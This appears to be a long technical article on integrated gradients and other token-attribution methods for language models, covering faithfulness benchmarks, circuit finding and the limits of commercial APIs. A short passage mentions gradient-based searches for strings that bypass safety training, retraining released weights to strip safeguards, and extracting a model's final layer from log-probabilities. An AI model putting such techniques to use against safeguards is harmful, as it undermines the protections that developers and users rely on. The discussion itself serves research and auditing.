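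The measure also becomes stricter as the prompt grows. If a prompt has 60 relevant tokens and 3,940 filler tokens, and each relevant token scores 20 times as much as each filler token, the ranking is perfect, but the relevant tokens receive only 23% of the total score (1,200 of 5,140 units). These scores are good enough to find the password, but they are badly off as an estimate of how much of the prediction came from the password sentence. With integrated gradients, positive and negative scores on the filler can cancel, so the result would also depend on whether one adds up signed or absolute values.

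### Rewriting the important words

Deleting words often leaves text unlike anything a language model has seen. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) instead uses a second language model to replace them. They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, and the second model fills the gaps with text meant to change the first model's classification. If this fails, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. A better attribution method should change more classifications with fewer masked tokens.

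They explained two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each task and one trained to follow instructions in general. They did not explain GPT-2. The table shows how often rewriting 200 short film reviews with a 1.4-billion-parameter model changed their classification.

| Tokens chosen by | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 67.5% | 34.5% |
| Removing one token at a time | 56.5% | 29.5% |
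| Gradient times input | 32.0% | 27.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 22.0% | 28.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 18.5% | 23.5% |
| Random choice | 22.5% | 21.0% |

Integrated gradients did about as well as random choice. The two differed by a few points, which is within sampling error for 200 reviews. Integrated gradients did somewhat better with longer reviews and the instruction-tuned model. With a 6-billion-parameter rewriter, it led to a change in 61.0% of cases, compared with 55.5% for random choice and 44.0% for the length of the gradient.

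The calculation put integrated gradients at a disadvantage by using a baseline of zeros and five right-endpoint steps. In the layer normalisation example above, five such steps would recover less than 2% of the total. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh don't report a completeness gap, so the scores may be far from the values the formula defines.

The way they compared two labels may also have distorted the scores. They computed the scores for the predicted label and for the alternative, divided each list by its length as a vector and then subtracted. By linearity, the plain difference would have explained the gap between the two outputs, but after the division it no longer does. If two tokens score (3, 4) for one label and (0, 1) for the other, the plain difference is (3, 3), so they matter equally. After the division, the difference is (0.6, −0.2). The division causes no distortion if one list is the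 exact negative of the other, as it would be for two probabilities that add up to 1, so the size of the distortion in this test is unclear. But scores from KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to outputs for altered inputs, were divided in the same way, and they also did no better than random choice on the fine-tuned model.

The test favors scores that measure how sensitive the output is to any change at a position over scores that measure a token's contribution relative to a baseline. For example, a rewriter can change the meaning of a review by replacing a neutral word with "not", even though the neutral word contributed little to the original classification. The length of the gradient measures this sensitivity, so it fits the test better.

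Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered review as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews. For the instruction-tuned model, deleting the tokens that integrated gradients chose made 77.4% of the altered reviews unnatural, while deleting the tokens with the longest gradient vectors made only about 20% unnatural. Rewriting the tokens instead kept the figure below 9% for both methods. A deletion test on such a model therefore damages the text more for some attribution methods than for others, and a method could appear to find important words just by choosing ones whose absence breaks the sentence. For the fine-tuned model, hardly any of the altered reviews were unnatural by this measure.

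### Removing equal amounts

Tests can also remove different amounts of text for different methods. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in an existing test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and sets the embeddings of the rest to zero. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the test kept an average of 18 words with integrated gradients and 80 with random scores. Random scores then outperformed integrated gradients, 0.132 to 0.089, on a measure of how well the remaining words preserve the output.

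To fix this, they raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results. On two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and five datasets, integrated gradients with 16 steps beat random scores at finding words that preserve the output. It averaged 0.504 on one model and 0.458 on the other, against 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. The plain gradient did about as well, at 0.500 and 0.467.

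The evidence is weaker for words whose removal changes the output. On one model, integrated gradients and random scores both averaged 0.499. On the other, integrated gradients averaged 0.864 and random scores 0.779, but much of that gap comes from one question-answering dataset with unusually large values. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.54 and 0.50, and the plain gradient does as well as integrated gradients.

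This test can't use the sign of a score, because a probability can't be negative. It also zeroes embeddings, so it shares the problem of unnatural inputs. Its main contribution is to show that a flaw in a metric can reverse a ranking even when the model and the attribution scores stay the same.

### Whole steps of reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) score sentences in a model's written reasoning on mathematics problems. They look for a small set of sentences that still leads to the right answer in at least four of five attempts. Starting with the least influential, they delete sentences one at a time, restoring any whose removal lowers accuracy or makes the remaining text too improbable.

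For the plain gradient, a sentence's influence is the size of the gradient of later tokens' probabilities with respect to its embeddings. As an alternative, Nikankin and colleagues tried integrated gradients with five steps and the average token embedding of the reasoning as the baseline. On one set of problems, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model needed the following share of the sentences:

| Order of deletion | Share of sentences left |
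|---|---|
| Random | 30.0% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% |
| Plain gradient | 27.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 26.1% |

Integrated gradients found the smallest set, but Nikankin and colleagues considered the gain too small to justify the extra computation and kept the plain gradient. For 40 sentences, the plain gradient takes about 40 backward passes and five-step integrated gradients about 200. The gain of 1.7 points may also be partly due to chance. The share had a standard deviation of about 14 points across the 121 problems, so its average has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

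The results fall in a narrow range partly because the procedure checks every deletion and undoes harmful ones, so even a random order ends with a fairly small set of sentences. A test that deleted sentences without checking would depend more on the ranking and could separate the methods better.

### Metric, model or method

These studies used integrated gradients in different forms:

| Source | Baseline | Steps | Compared with the plain gradient |
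|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Zeros | Captum's default, 50 | Worse on all six tasks |
| Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh | Zeros | 5 | Much worse on short reviews with the fine-tuned model, mixed elsewhere |
| Huang and Chan | Not specified | 16 | About equal |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Average token | 5 | Slightly better, at about five times the cost |
| Im and colleagues | No edits | 16 | Not compared |

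Some of the disagreement comes from the metric. When Huang and Chan changed only how much text was kept, random scores no longer beat integrated gradients. Other differences come from the model. With the same reviews and the same rewriter, gradient length beat random choice by 45 points on the fine-tuned Gemma but by 13.5 on the instruction-tuned one. The method's settings also matter. Ye and colleagues changed only the baseline of integrated gradients and got different accuracies on the same model and tasks.

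The causes of the poor results for integrated gradients are harder to identify. Numerical error could largely explain the results of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, but it is less likely to explain those of Ye and colleagues, given Captum's default of 50 unevenly spaced points. For their results, the zero baseline, the unmatched target and a real weakness of the method remain possible causes. None of the studies in the table varied the baseline, the number of steps and the metric together, and none scored the input tokens of GPT-2. Such an experiment would take little compute on GPT-2 small.

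The evidence rules out substituting unchecked integrated gradients scores for measured effects. In most of these tests, using a single gradient or removing tokens directly did as well or better. The effect of removing a token can be measured by removing it and comparing the outputs.

### Circuits in GPT-2 small

Researchers have also used integrated gradients on GPT-2 small to find circuits, the sets of internal components that carry out a task. This work explicitly treats the effect measured by activation patching as the truth and integrated gradients as an approximation to it. Activation patching requires two prompts, such as the milk sentence and a copy with other names. The method runs the model on the milk sentence, replaces one component's output with that component's output on the copy, and records the change in the target score.

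A finer version patches a single connection, or edge, between two components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if we count the embeddings, 144 attention heads, 12 feed-forward parts and the output as components, and treat each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Patching the edges one at a time takes that many forward passes for every pair of prompts.

Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

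$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the changed prompt, $x_v$ is the input to $v$ and $L$ is the target score. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide all the numbers. But the gradient can mislead here as it does for tokens. In the earlier example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, patching $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, while the estimate is 0 because the curve is flat at 2.

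A variant from 2024, first tested on GPT-2 small, replaces this gradient with the average gradient at several points between the two prompts' embeddings. In the ReLU example, the average slope is 0.5 and the estimate is exactly −1. The baseline is another ordinary prompt, which avoids the problems of an all-zero input.

More steps don't always bring the estimate closer to the result of patching one edge, because the path changes everything together. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ in $a(b + c - bc)$ stand for edges, patching them one at a time gives effects of 1, 0 and 0, while the average along the path approaches 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 with more steps. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When the Redwood team disabled the heads that promote the right name, backup heads partly replaced them.

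Averaged scores can be more useful than exact single-edge effects for finding a circuit. The usual test of a circuit keeps the selected edges and patches all the others at once. Selecting by single-edge effects would keep only $a$, and the output would fall to 0. Selecting every edge with a positive averaged score would keep all three edges and preserve the output. The single-edge test also uses activation patching as the ground truth, but it patches only one edge.

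How much averaging gradients helps depends on the model. In the *Matryoshka attribution* benchmark, using more steps greatly improved attributions for a Qwen model on the task of picking the right name, but hardly improved them for GPT-2, for which a few gradients seem to be enough.

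## What integrated gradients needs that a model API withholds

Researchers test integrated gradients on models whose weights they can load. Most people use the strongest models through an API, which lets a program send text to the provider's servers and get text back. Integrated gradients needs five things from a model, and a text API doesn't fully provide any of them.

| Requirement | Purpose | What a text API offers |
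|---|---|---|
| Input vectors that match no token | Running the model between the baseline and the prompt | Text, images or files only |
| The exact target score | Measuring the change to be explained | At best, log-probabilities for a few likely tokens |
| The gradient of that score | Finding each token's share of the change | Nothing |
| The tokenizer and the full prompt | Knowing which positions receive scores | Token counts, and a prompt that the server may rearrange |
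| A repeatable forward pass | Comparing one run with another | No guarantee, and sometimes a new model under an old name |

A user who could submit arbitrary vectors to a closed model wouldn't need gradients, although explanations of why attribution is hard on these models tend to focus on the missing gradients. For example, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that rely on gradients or activations as incompatible with closed APIs, which is true of the usual software.

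### Replacing gradients with small differences

A token's score uses its 768 partial derivatives only in one combination. Let $z$ be a point on the path, and let $d_t$ be the difference between the prompt and the baseline at token $t$, with zeros at all other positions. At $z$, the token contributes

$$\sum_{i \in t} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(z)}{\partial x_i} \;\approx\; \frac{F(z + h\,d_t) - F(z)}{h}$$

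for a small $h$. The left side is a directional derivative, the rate at which the target score changes as the token's whole embedding moves from its baseline towards its real value. The right side needs only two runs of the model.

For the earlier function $F = uv^2$, the point halfway from (0, 0) to (1, 2) has $u = 0.5$, $v = 1$ and $F = 0.5$. Moving $v$ by another 1% of its full distance, to 1.02, raises $F$ to 0.5202. Dividing the rise by 0.01 gives 2.02, close to the exact value of 2.

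For a prompt of 100 tokens, each step takes one forward pass at $z$ and one more per token, or 101, so 50 steps take 5,050. Backpropagation needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes, which is about 50 times less compute if a backward pass takes as much as a forward one. The 5,050 short requests are still affordable. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) gives the September price of GPT-6 Luna, a small model, as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At 100 input tokens and at most 16 output tokens each, they would cost about 9 cents in total.

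The provider wouldn't even have to reveal its embedding table. It could accept an instruction such as "use a point 30% of the way from the baseline token to ' Mary'" and look up the vectors itself.

A small $h$ requires precise scores, because dividing by $h$ magnifies every error. Suppose a service rounds log-probabilities to the nearest 0.01 and the user sets $h$ to 0.01. Each estimated derivative can then be off by up to 1. If the rounding errors are independent, averaging over 50 steps reduces the typical error in a token's score to about 0.06, which is still too large for a token whose true score is 0.1. A larger $h$ reduces this error but makes the estimate less accurate wherever the target score curves.

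### Why text can't replace the vectors

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, define a token's sensitivity as the effect of changing it by ever smaller amounts. They point out that such changes are undefined for a user who can only choose among tokens. The smallest change this user can make is to swap a token for its nearest neighbour, which is another word.

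More queries don't solve this, because two models, such as $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ compared earlier, can agree on every combination of words and still have different integrated gradients scores. Even a user who tests every combination and reads every output exactly can't tell which scores are right. The missing information is how the model behaves at inputs between the token embeddings. A user could recover it only by knowing enough about the architecture to reconstruct the model from its outputs.

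The restriction to text is therefore the decisive one. Even if an API returned perfectly repeatable log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, we could not in general use it to compute integrated gradients.

The one exception is a baseline prompt that differs from the original in a single token, because the target scores for the two prompts are then enough to calculate that token's attribution. If the prompts differ in several tokens, the two scores give the sum of those tokens' attributions but not how to divide it among them.

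### What the services return

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 without log-probabilities, according to its changelog. According to the November 25 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, other GPT-6 models provide log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none", which turns off the reasoning the model writes before answering. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2.

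According to the November 25 version of OpenAI's *Create a model response*, where log-probabilities are available, the service returns them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and sometimes for fewer. A token missing from a full list of 20 has a probability of at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%, because each listed token is at least as likely. Its probability could be 4% or one in a billion, a difference of 17.5 in log-probability. This would often affect comparisons between prompts. For example, if the baseline replaces John and Mary with Tom and Anna, " Mary" may well drop off the list.

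These rules have changed from model to model. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, but says they got some from GPT-5.1.

Anthropic offers an interface to Claude that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. As of June 2026, this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of Anthropic's compatibility page. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, so users can't set these models to always pick the most likely token.

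Google's support for log-probabilities is less clear. According to an undated reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini doesn't yet return them through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. But LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models, documents a setting for Google's models that returns log-probabilities for 1 to 20 candidate tokens at each step. The description is undated and doesn't specify which Gemini models support the setting.

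### Hidden reasoning, prompts and changes

As of June 2026, OpenAI's API showed only an optional summary of the reasoning that its models write before answering. An example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning the user pays for but can't read. The API can also send an encrypted copy of the reasoning for the user's program to return with the next request. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes two providers that send such copies.

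Hidden reasoning would make even an exact log-probability hard to interpret. Suppose the model writes "the answer is Mary" in its reasoning and then answers " Mary". The probability of the answer given that reasoning is close to 100%, whatever the prompt contributed. The probability given the prompt alone is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. A user has to choose which of these probabilities to explain, and can't score the reasoning tokens for either one without seeing them.

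The prompt the model receives may also differ from the one the user sent. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a later English version of the compatibility page, explains that the interface moves all system and developer messages into a single system field, wherever they appeared in the conversation. For chat models in general, the server also adds markers to separate the speakers, and integrated gradients would score those markers too. OpenAI's usage report gives the number of input tokens but not their boundaries, so a user without the tokenizer can't tell exactly which pieces of text the scores belong to.

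Random sampling and small numerical differences can both make results vary between runs. Sampling changes the generated text but not the log-probabilities of the first token, because the model computes those before picking a token. Numerical differences are more serious because they change the log-probabilities. One user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* calls OpenAI's log-probabilities "flaky, quantized, error-prone", but gives no measurements.

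The model can also change between runs. OpenAI's changelog lists updates to the model behind the name "chat-latest" in June, August and October 2026. Someone who measures one prompt before an update and another after it would partly measure the difference between two models.

### Grades of access

| Access | What the user can do | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read answers | No |
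| Text and log-probabilities | Also read the scores of some next tokens | Only for a baseline that differs in one token |
| Hosted open model with access to internals | Run code on the model and receive gradients | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Run and change everything | Yes, given enough memory |
| Access for outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to | Only if the agreement covers gradients or arbitrary input vectors |

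The boundary between the first two grades is not sharp. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, distinguish text-only access from access to the logits of all tokens at every output position. With the logits, they keep the original answer fixed and compute its average log-probability after each change to the prompt. OpenAI's list of 20 tokens falls between the two. It can be enough for a one-token answer. In a longer answer, the model may generate a different second token after the prompt changes, and every later log-probability is then for a different answer.

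A hosted service can support the full method without giving users the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project, hosts open models on its own servers, runs researchers' code on them, and can return gradients. This helps people who lack the hardware for a large model. A commercial service that offers an open model only through a text API doesn't return gradients, but its users can download the weights and compute the attributions elsewhere.

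OpenAI gives different levels of access to different models. Anyone can download the weights of its gpt-oss models and read their raw reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out access to the raw reasoning of its hosted models "for the time being".

Access for outside evaluators is harder to classify because it depends on each agreement. An evaluator may get early access to a model and still be limited to sending it text. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Anthropic, which has researched Claude's internals, with most practitioners, who can only use the API.

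### Why developers withhold internals

Developers cite safety and competition as their reasons. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of the reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it also cited competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning.

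Log-probabilities can reveal part of the model. GPT-2 small computes all 50,257 logits from one vector of 768 numbers, so its logits for different prompts all lie in the same 768-dimensional space. Someone who collects enough of them can find that dimension and recover the final weight matrix up to an unknown linear transformation. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues used this method in 2024 to extract the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. The attack doesn't recover the rest of the model, but it gives providers a reason to limit the scores they return.

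Attackers can also use gradients to search efficiently for strings that bypass a model's safety training. Releasing the weights is riskier still, because the developer can't take them back and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

### Why auditors want them

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that an auditor who can only send prompts may miss failures that gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning or a study of the model's internal states would find. It also argues that technical, physical and legal safeguards can limit leaks, so a developer can give auditors access to more than text without publishing its weights.

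Rezaee and colleagues argue that the opacity of language models impedes their responsible use in medicine and law. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two requests for legal advice. One answer depends most on the alleged crime, but the other depends on the person's name. An auditor would want to investigate the second answer because the name should be irrelevant.

That example doesn't require access to model internals, though. An auditor can change the name and see whether the advice changes, which is a more direct test than an integrated gradients score. Failures that prompts alone may not uncover are a stronger reason for deeper access than token attribution is.

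For token attribution, an auditor also needs much less than the weights. The developer could run integrated gradients on its own servers and return one score per token and the completeness gap. If the baseline is an ordinary prompt and the service returns the relevant log-probabilities, the auditor can check the scores' total with two normal requests. If the baseline differs from the prompt in only one token, the same check works for that token's score. Neither check would detect an error in how the developer's software divided the total among several tokens.

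## Estimating token influence from text alone

A user who can only send text can still change the prompt and see how the answer changes. Every attribution method for this setting has to specify how to change the prompt and how to turn the change in the answer into a number.

### Changing the prompt and scoring the answer

The simplest change is to delete a token, but a user can also replace it with a filler, a near-synonym or another word of the same kind. The same changes work on whole phrases or sentences, which takes fewer calls to the model and disrupts the grammar less.

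If the service returns log-probabilities, the target score can be the log-probability of the original answer. Without them, the crudest option is to check whether the answer changes. In the milk sentence, " Mary" has a probability of 70%. A deletion that lowers it to 40% would count as no change, as long as " Mary" is still the most likely token.

Comparing the original and new answers as texts gives a finer scale. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five such comparisons for their framework MExGen. One measures the similarity between the two answers' embeddings, and another, BERTScore, matches their individual tokens by embedding. Two use the probability that a second language model would generate the original answer when given the new one. The last uses a model to judge whether each answer implies the other.

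The five comparisons mostly agreed with each other but less well with log-probabilities. On a small summarisation model, their attribution scores had rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with each other, but only 0.43 to 0.58 with the scores based on log-probabilities. On a question-answering model, the correlations with the log-probability scores were 0.37 to 0.39. Agreement between two text-based scores is therefore weak evidence that either matches the model's probabilities.

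Each comparison also misses some differences between texts. Dehghani and colleagues use Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words of one text must move in an embedding space to become the words of the other. It treats a text as a bag of words, so the distance between "John gave Mary the milk" and "Mary gave John the milk" is zero.

### Removing tokens singly or in chunks

The most direct method deletes one token at a time and records how far the score falls. A 100-token prompt takes 101 calls, including one for the original. Deleting whole words instead takes about a quarter fewer calls, according to Leap.

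The method gives a token a score of zero if another token makes up for its removal, as with the two statements $b$ and $c$ in $a(b + c - bc)$. It can also give a token a high score just because removing it makes the sentence ungrammatical.

Leap's open-source tool, PIZZA, can save calls through hierarchical perturbation:

1. Split the prompt into large, overlapping chunks.
2. Delete or replace each chunk and score the change in the answer.
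3. Split the chunks whose scores exceed a threshold, by default the midpoint of the range of scores, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the chunks are single tokens.

If only one token in a 100-token prompt matters and the chunks don't overlap, repeated halving finds it in about 14 calls, plus one for the original prompt. If every token matters, Leap estimates that the overlapping version could need four or more calls per token. The search can also miss tokens that matter when they are in a large chunk. If one token raises the score and another in the same chunk lowers it equally, deleting the chunk doesn't change the score, so the search discards both.

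Leap's example is a puzzle that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model has to say in one word what John thinks is in the box. Leap writes that the instruction "Answer in 1 word" scored higher than the box's actual contents.

| Part of the prompt | Highest token score | Sum of token scores |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary puts an apple in the box." | 0.36 ("apple") | 1.60 |
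| "The box is labelled 'pencils'." | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| "Answer in 1 word." | 0.31 ("word") | 1.14 |

The published scores support this claim only if the whole instruction is compared with "an apple", whose token scores add up to 0.51. The highest-scoring token in the prompt is "apple". The scores show more clearly that the label, on which the right answer depends, had little influence. But nearly all of the label's tokens score exactly 0.09, probably because the search never split that chunk, so the scores can't show which words in it mattered.

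PIZZA also doesn't have access to the tokenizers of closed models, so it uses GPT-2's. Its scores for "pen", "cil" and "s" may therefore describe pieces that GPT-3.5 didn't process as separate tokens.

### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

Deleting several tokens at once can reveal redundancy, but the effect then has to be divided among them. LIME, a method from 2016, does this with a regression. It deletes many random sets of tokens, scores each answer and fits

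$$\text{score} \approx w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_n z_n$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is in the prompt and 0 if not. The coefficient $w_i$ is the token's attribution score. LIME usually gives more weight in the fit to prompts that are closer to the original.

For $a(b + c - bc)$, an equally weighted linear fit to all eight combinations of inputs gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. $b$ now gets some credit because it raises the output by 1 when $a$ is present and $c$ is absent, which is one of the four combinations of $a$ and $c$. The scores add up to 1.25, although the function rises by only 1. A linear model can't represent the dependence between the inputs, so it spreads the effect across them.

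By default, LIME calls the model thousands of times, regardless of the prompt's length. C-LIME, a version by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, makes only five or ten calls per unit of text and deletes at most two or three units at a time. It scores sentences first, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words. Their other variant, L-SHAP, estimates Shapley values but deletes only units close to the one it is scoring.

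To test the scores, they removed the highest-scoring text until 20% of the tokens were gone and measured how much the answer changed. Higher numbers mean a larger change, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Task and model | One unit at a time | C-LIME | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSUM), DistilBART | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
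| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| Questions about a text, Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 38.5 |

PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that gives all tokens in a span the same score, did worse than the three MExGen methods in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model (all but the third row). Removing one unit at a time did nearly as well as C-LIME and L-SHAP, so their extra calls gained little on this test. DistilBART was scored by log-probability, and the larger models by text alone.

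C-LIME limits how many tokens it deletes at once, which keeps the text readable but makes redundancy easy to miss. A prompt of 100 tokens contains 4,950 pairs, so 500 deletions of two tokens each would cover at most about a tenth of them. L-SHAP never deletes two copies of a fact together if they are far apart, so both can score zero.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked each model to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary it had written. For IBM's Granite-3.3, measured with log-probabilities, the model's own ranking scored 9.5 on one dataset, while C-LIME scored 18.9. For the larger DeepSeek-V3, measured with text-based scores, the gap was much smaller, at 10.5 against 12.7 on one dataset and 13.5 against 14.1 on the other.

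In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations based on BERTScore better described how the model had produced its summary, while 35% preferred those based on log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measures perception. It doesn't show that the BERTScore explanations are more faithful, since the participants couldn't see what the model relied on.

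### The closest relative of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves all the token embeddings together from a baseline to their actual values. A token in text can't be partly present, so a text-only method with the same structure includes each token at random and raises the probability of inclusion from 0 to 1 for all tokens together.

Let $v(S)$ be the target score when the prompt contains only the tokens in the set $S$. If we keep each token $i$ with probability $x_i$, independently of the others, the expected score is

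$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{S} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - x_j)$$

*Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) introduced this function to divide the winnings of a game. It is linear in each variable and equals $v$ whenever all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

Now apply integrated gradients to $f$, with a baseline of all zeros (the empty prompt) and an input of all ones (the full prompt). Every probability rises together from 0 to 1, and token $i$ receives

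$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(p, \dots, p)\, dp$$

Since $f$ is linear in $x_i$, its slope is the expected score with token $i$ minus the expected score without it. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes this out as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(p, \dots, p) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p^{s} (1-p)^{n-1-s} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

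where $s$ is the number of tokens in $S$. Only the powers of $p$ depend on $p$, and their integral is

$$\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-1-s}\, dp = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

The tokens can be added in $n!$ orders. In $s!\,(n-1-s)!$ of them, the tokens in $S$ come first and token $i$ comes next. The integral therefore averages the effect of adding token $i$ over all orders, which is the definition of the Shapley value.

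To see the link, suppose each token has a random number between 0 and 1 and appears when $p$ passes that number. Each token is then present with probability $p$, and as $p$ rises, the tokens appear one at a time in a random order.

For $a(b + c - bc)$, the expected score has the same formula as the function itself, because the function is already linear in each input. Its slopes are therefore the same as before, $2p - p^2$ for $a$ and $p - p^2$ for $b$ and $c$. Different values of $p$ reproduce the other methods' results:

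| Chance of keeping each other token | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Equivalent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Deleting one token at a time |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Linear fit to all combinations, equally weighted |
| Average from 0 to 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Shapley value |

The last row matches integrated gradients. The two methods differ when the model's function isn't linear in each input. For example, integrated gradients gave 2/3 and 1/3 for $x_1^2 x_2$. Halfway along the path, it runs the model once with both inputs at half strength and gets an output of 0.125. The text-only method instead averages the scores of four ordinary prompts and gets 0.25, because only the complete prompt scores 1. The text-only method's expected score is $x_1 x_2$, so each input receives 1/2.

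In a game with very many small players, by contrast, a coalition can contain half of every group and have its own value, so *The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988) can apply the diagonal formula directly to the function.

### Sampling Shapley values

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders, add the tokens one at a time in each order, and average the changes for each token. For a prompt of 100 tokens, each order takes 99 calls besides those for the empty and full prompts, which all orders share, so 100 orders take about 9,900 calls. With that many orders, the estimated score of $b$ in the example, about 0.17, would have a standard error of 0.04.

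*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) instead estimates the integral over $p$. It samples random subsets at several values of $p$ and averages the effects of adding a token. We can reuse each subset for all tokens by switching each token in or out in turn, which takes 101 model calls per subset for 100 tokens.

Regression offers another route. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes how a linear fit like LIME's produces Shapley values if each subset of $s$ out of $n$ tokens has the weight

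$$\frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\, (n - s)}$$

The fit must also reproduce the scores of the empty and full prompts exactly. With three tokens, each of the six remaining subsets has a weight of 1/3, and the fit to $a(b + c - bc)$ gives 2/3 for $a$ and 1/6 each for $b$ and $c$. The survey also reports that pairing each sampled subset with its complement makes convergence about ten times faster. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a newsletter post, puts the practical minimum for Shapley values at a couple of hundred calls.

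Sampling can't solve the problem of broken text, because each sample is missing half of its tokens on average. One sample of the milk sentence could be "After Mary to the, gave of to", and the model's response to such fragments affects the score as much as its response to nearly complete sentences. Deleting many tokens reveals redundancy that deleting a few would miss, but it also makes the prompt much less like normal text.

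Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a BERT model to fill the gaps left by removed words with plausible ones, and found no measurable benefit over simple deletion. Using whole sentences as the units preserves grammar better, but the scores then don't show which words mattered.

### Separating an effect from sampling noise

If a service samples its answers at random, the answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. Suppose a model answers "Mary" 70% of the time. With 40 answers per prompt, the difference between two prompts' measured shares of "Mary" has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Reducing this to 2.5 points, enough to detect a 5-point drop with reasonable confidence, would take about 670 answers per prompt, or about 68,000 calls for the original prompt and 100 single-token deletions.

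Rauba and colleagues developed distribution-based sensitivity analysis to separate real changes from this noise. It works as follows:

1. Sample a set of answers to the original prompt. The default in their code is 40.
2. Replace one word with a near-synonym and sample a new set. They had GPT-4 suggest the synonyms and list three for each word.
3. Convert all answers to embeddings and compute the energy distance between the two sets. This is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within each set.
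4. Shuffle the answers between the sets several hundred times and recompute the distance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the real one.
5. Average the distances and p-values over the synonyms, and over all occurrences of the word.

A yes-or-no answer shows why the shuffling is needed. If two different answers are a distance of 1 apart, the energy distance is twice the squared difference between the shares of "yes". A drop from 70% to 60% gives 0.02, but two sets of 40 answers to the same prompt would differ by 0.021 on average by chance.

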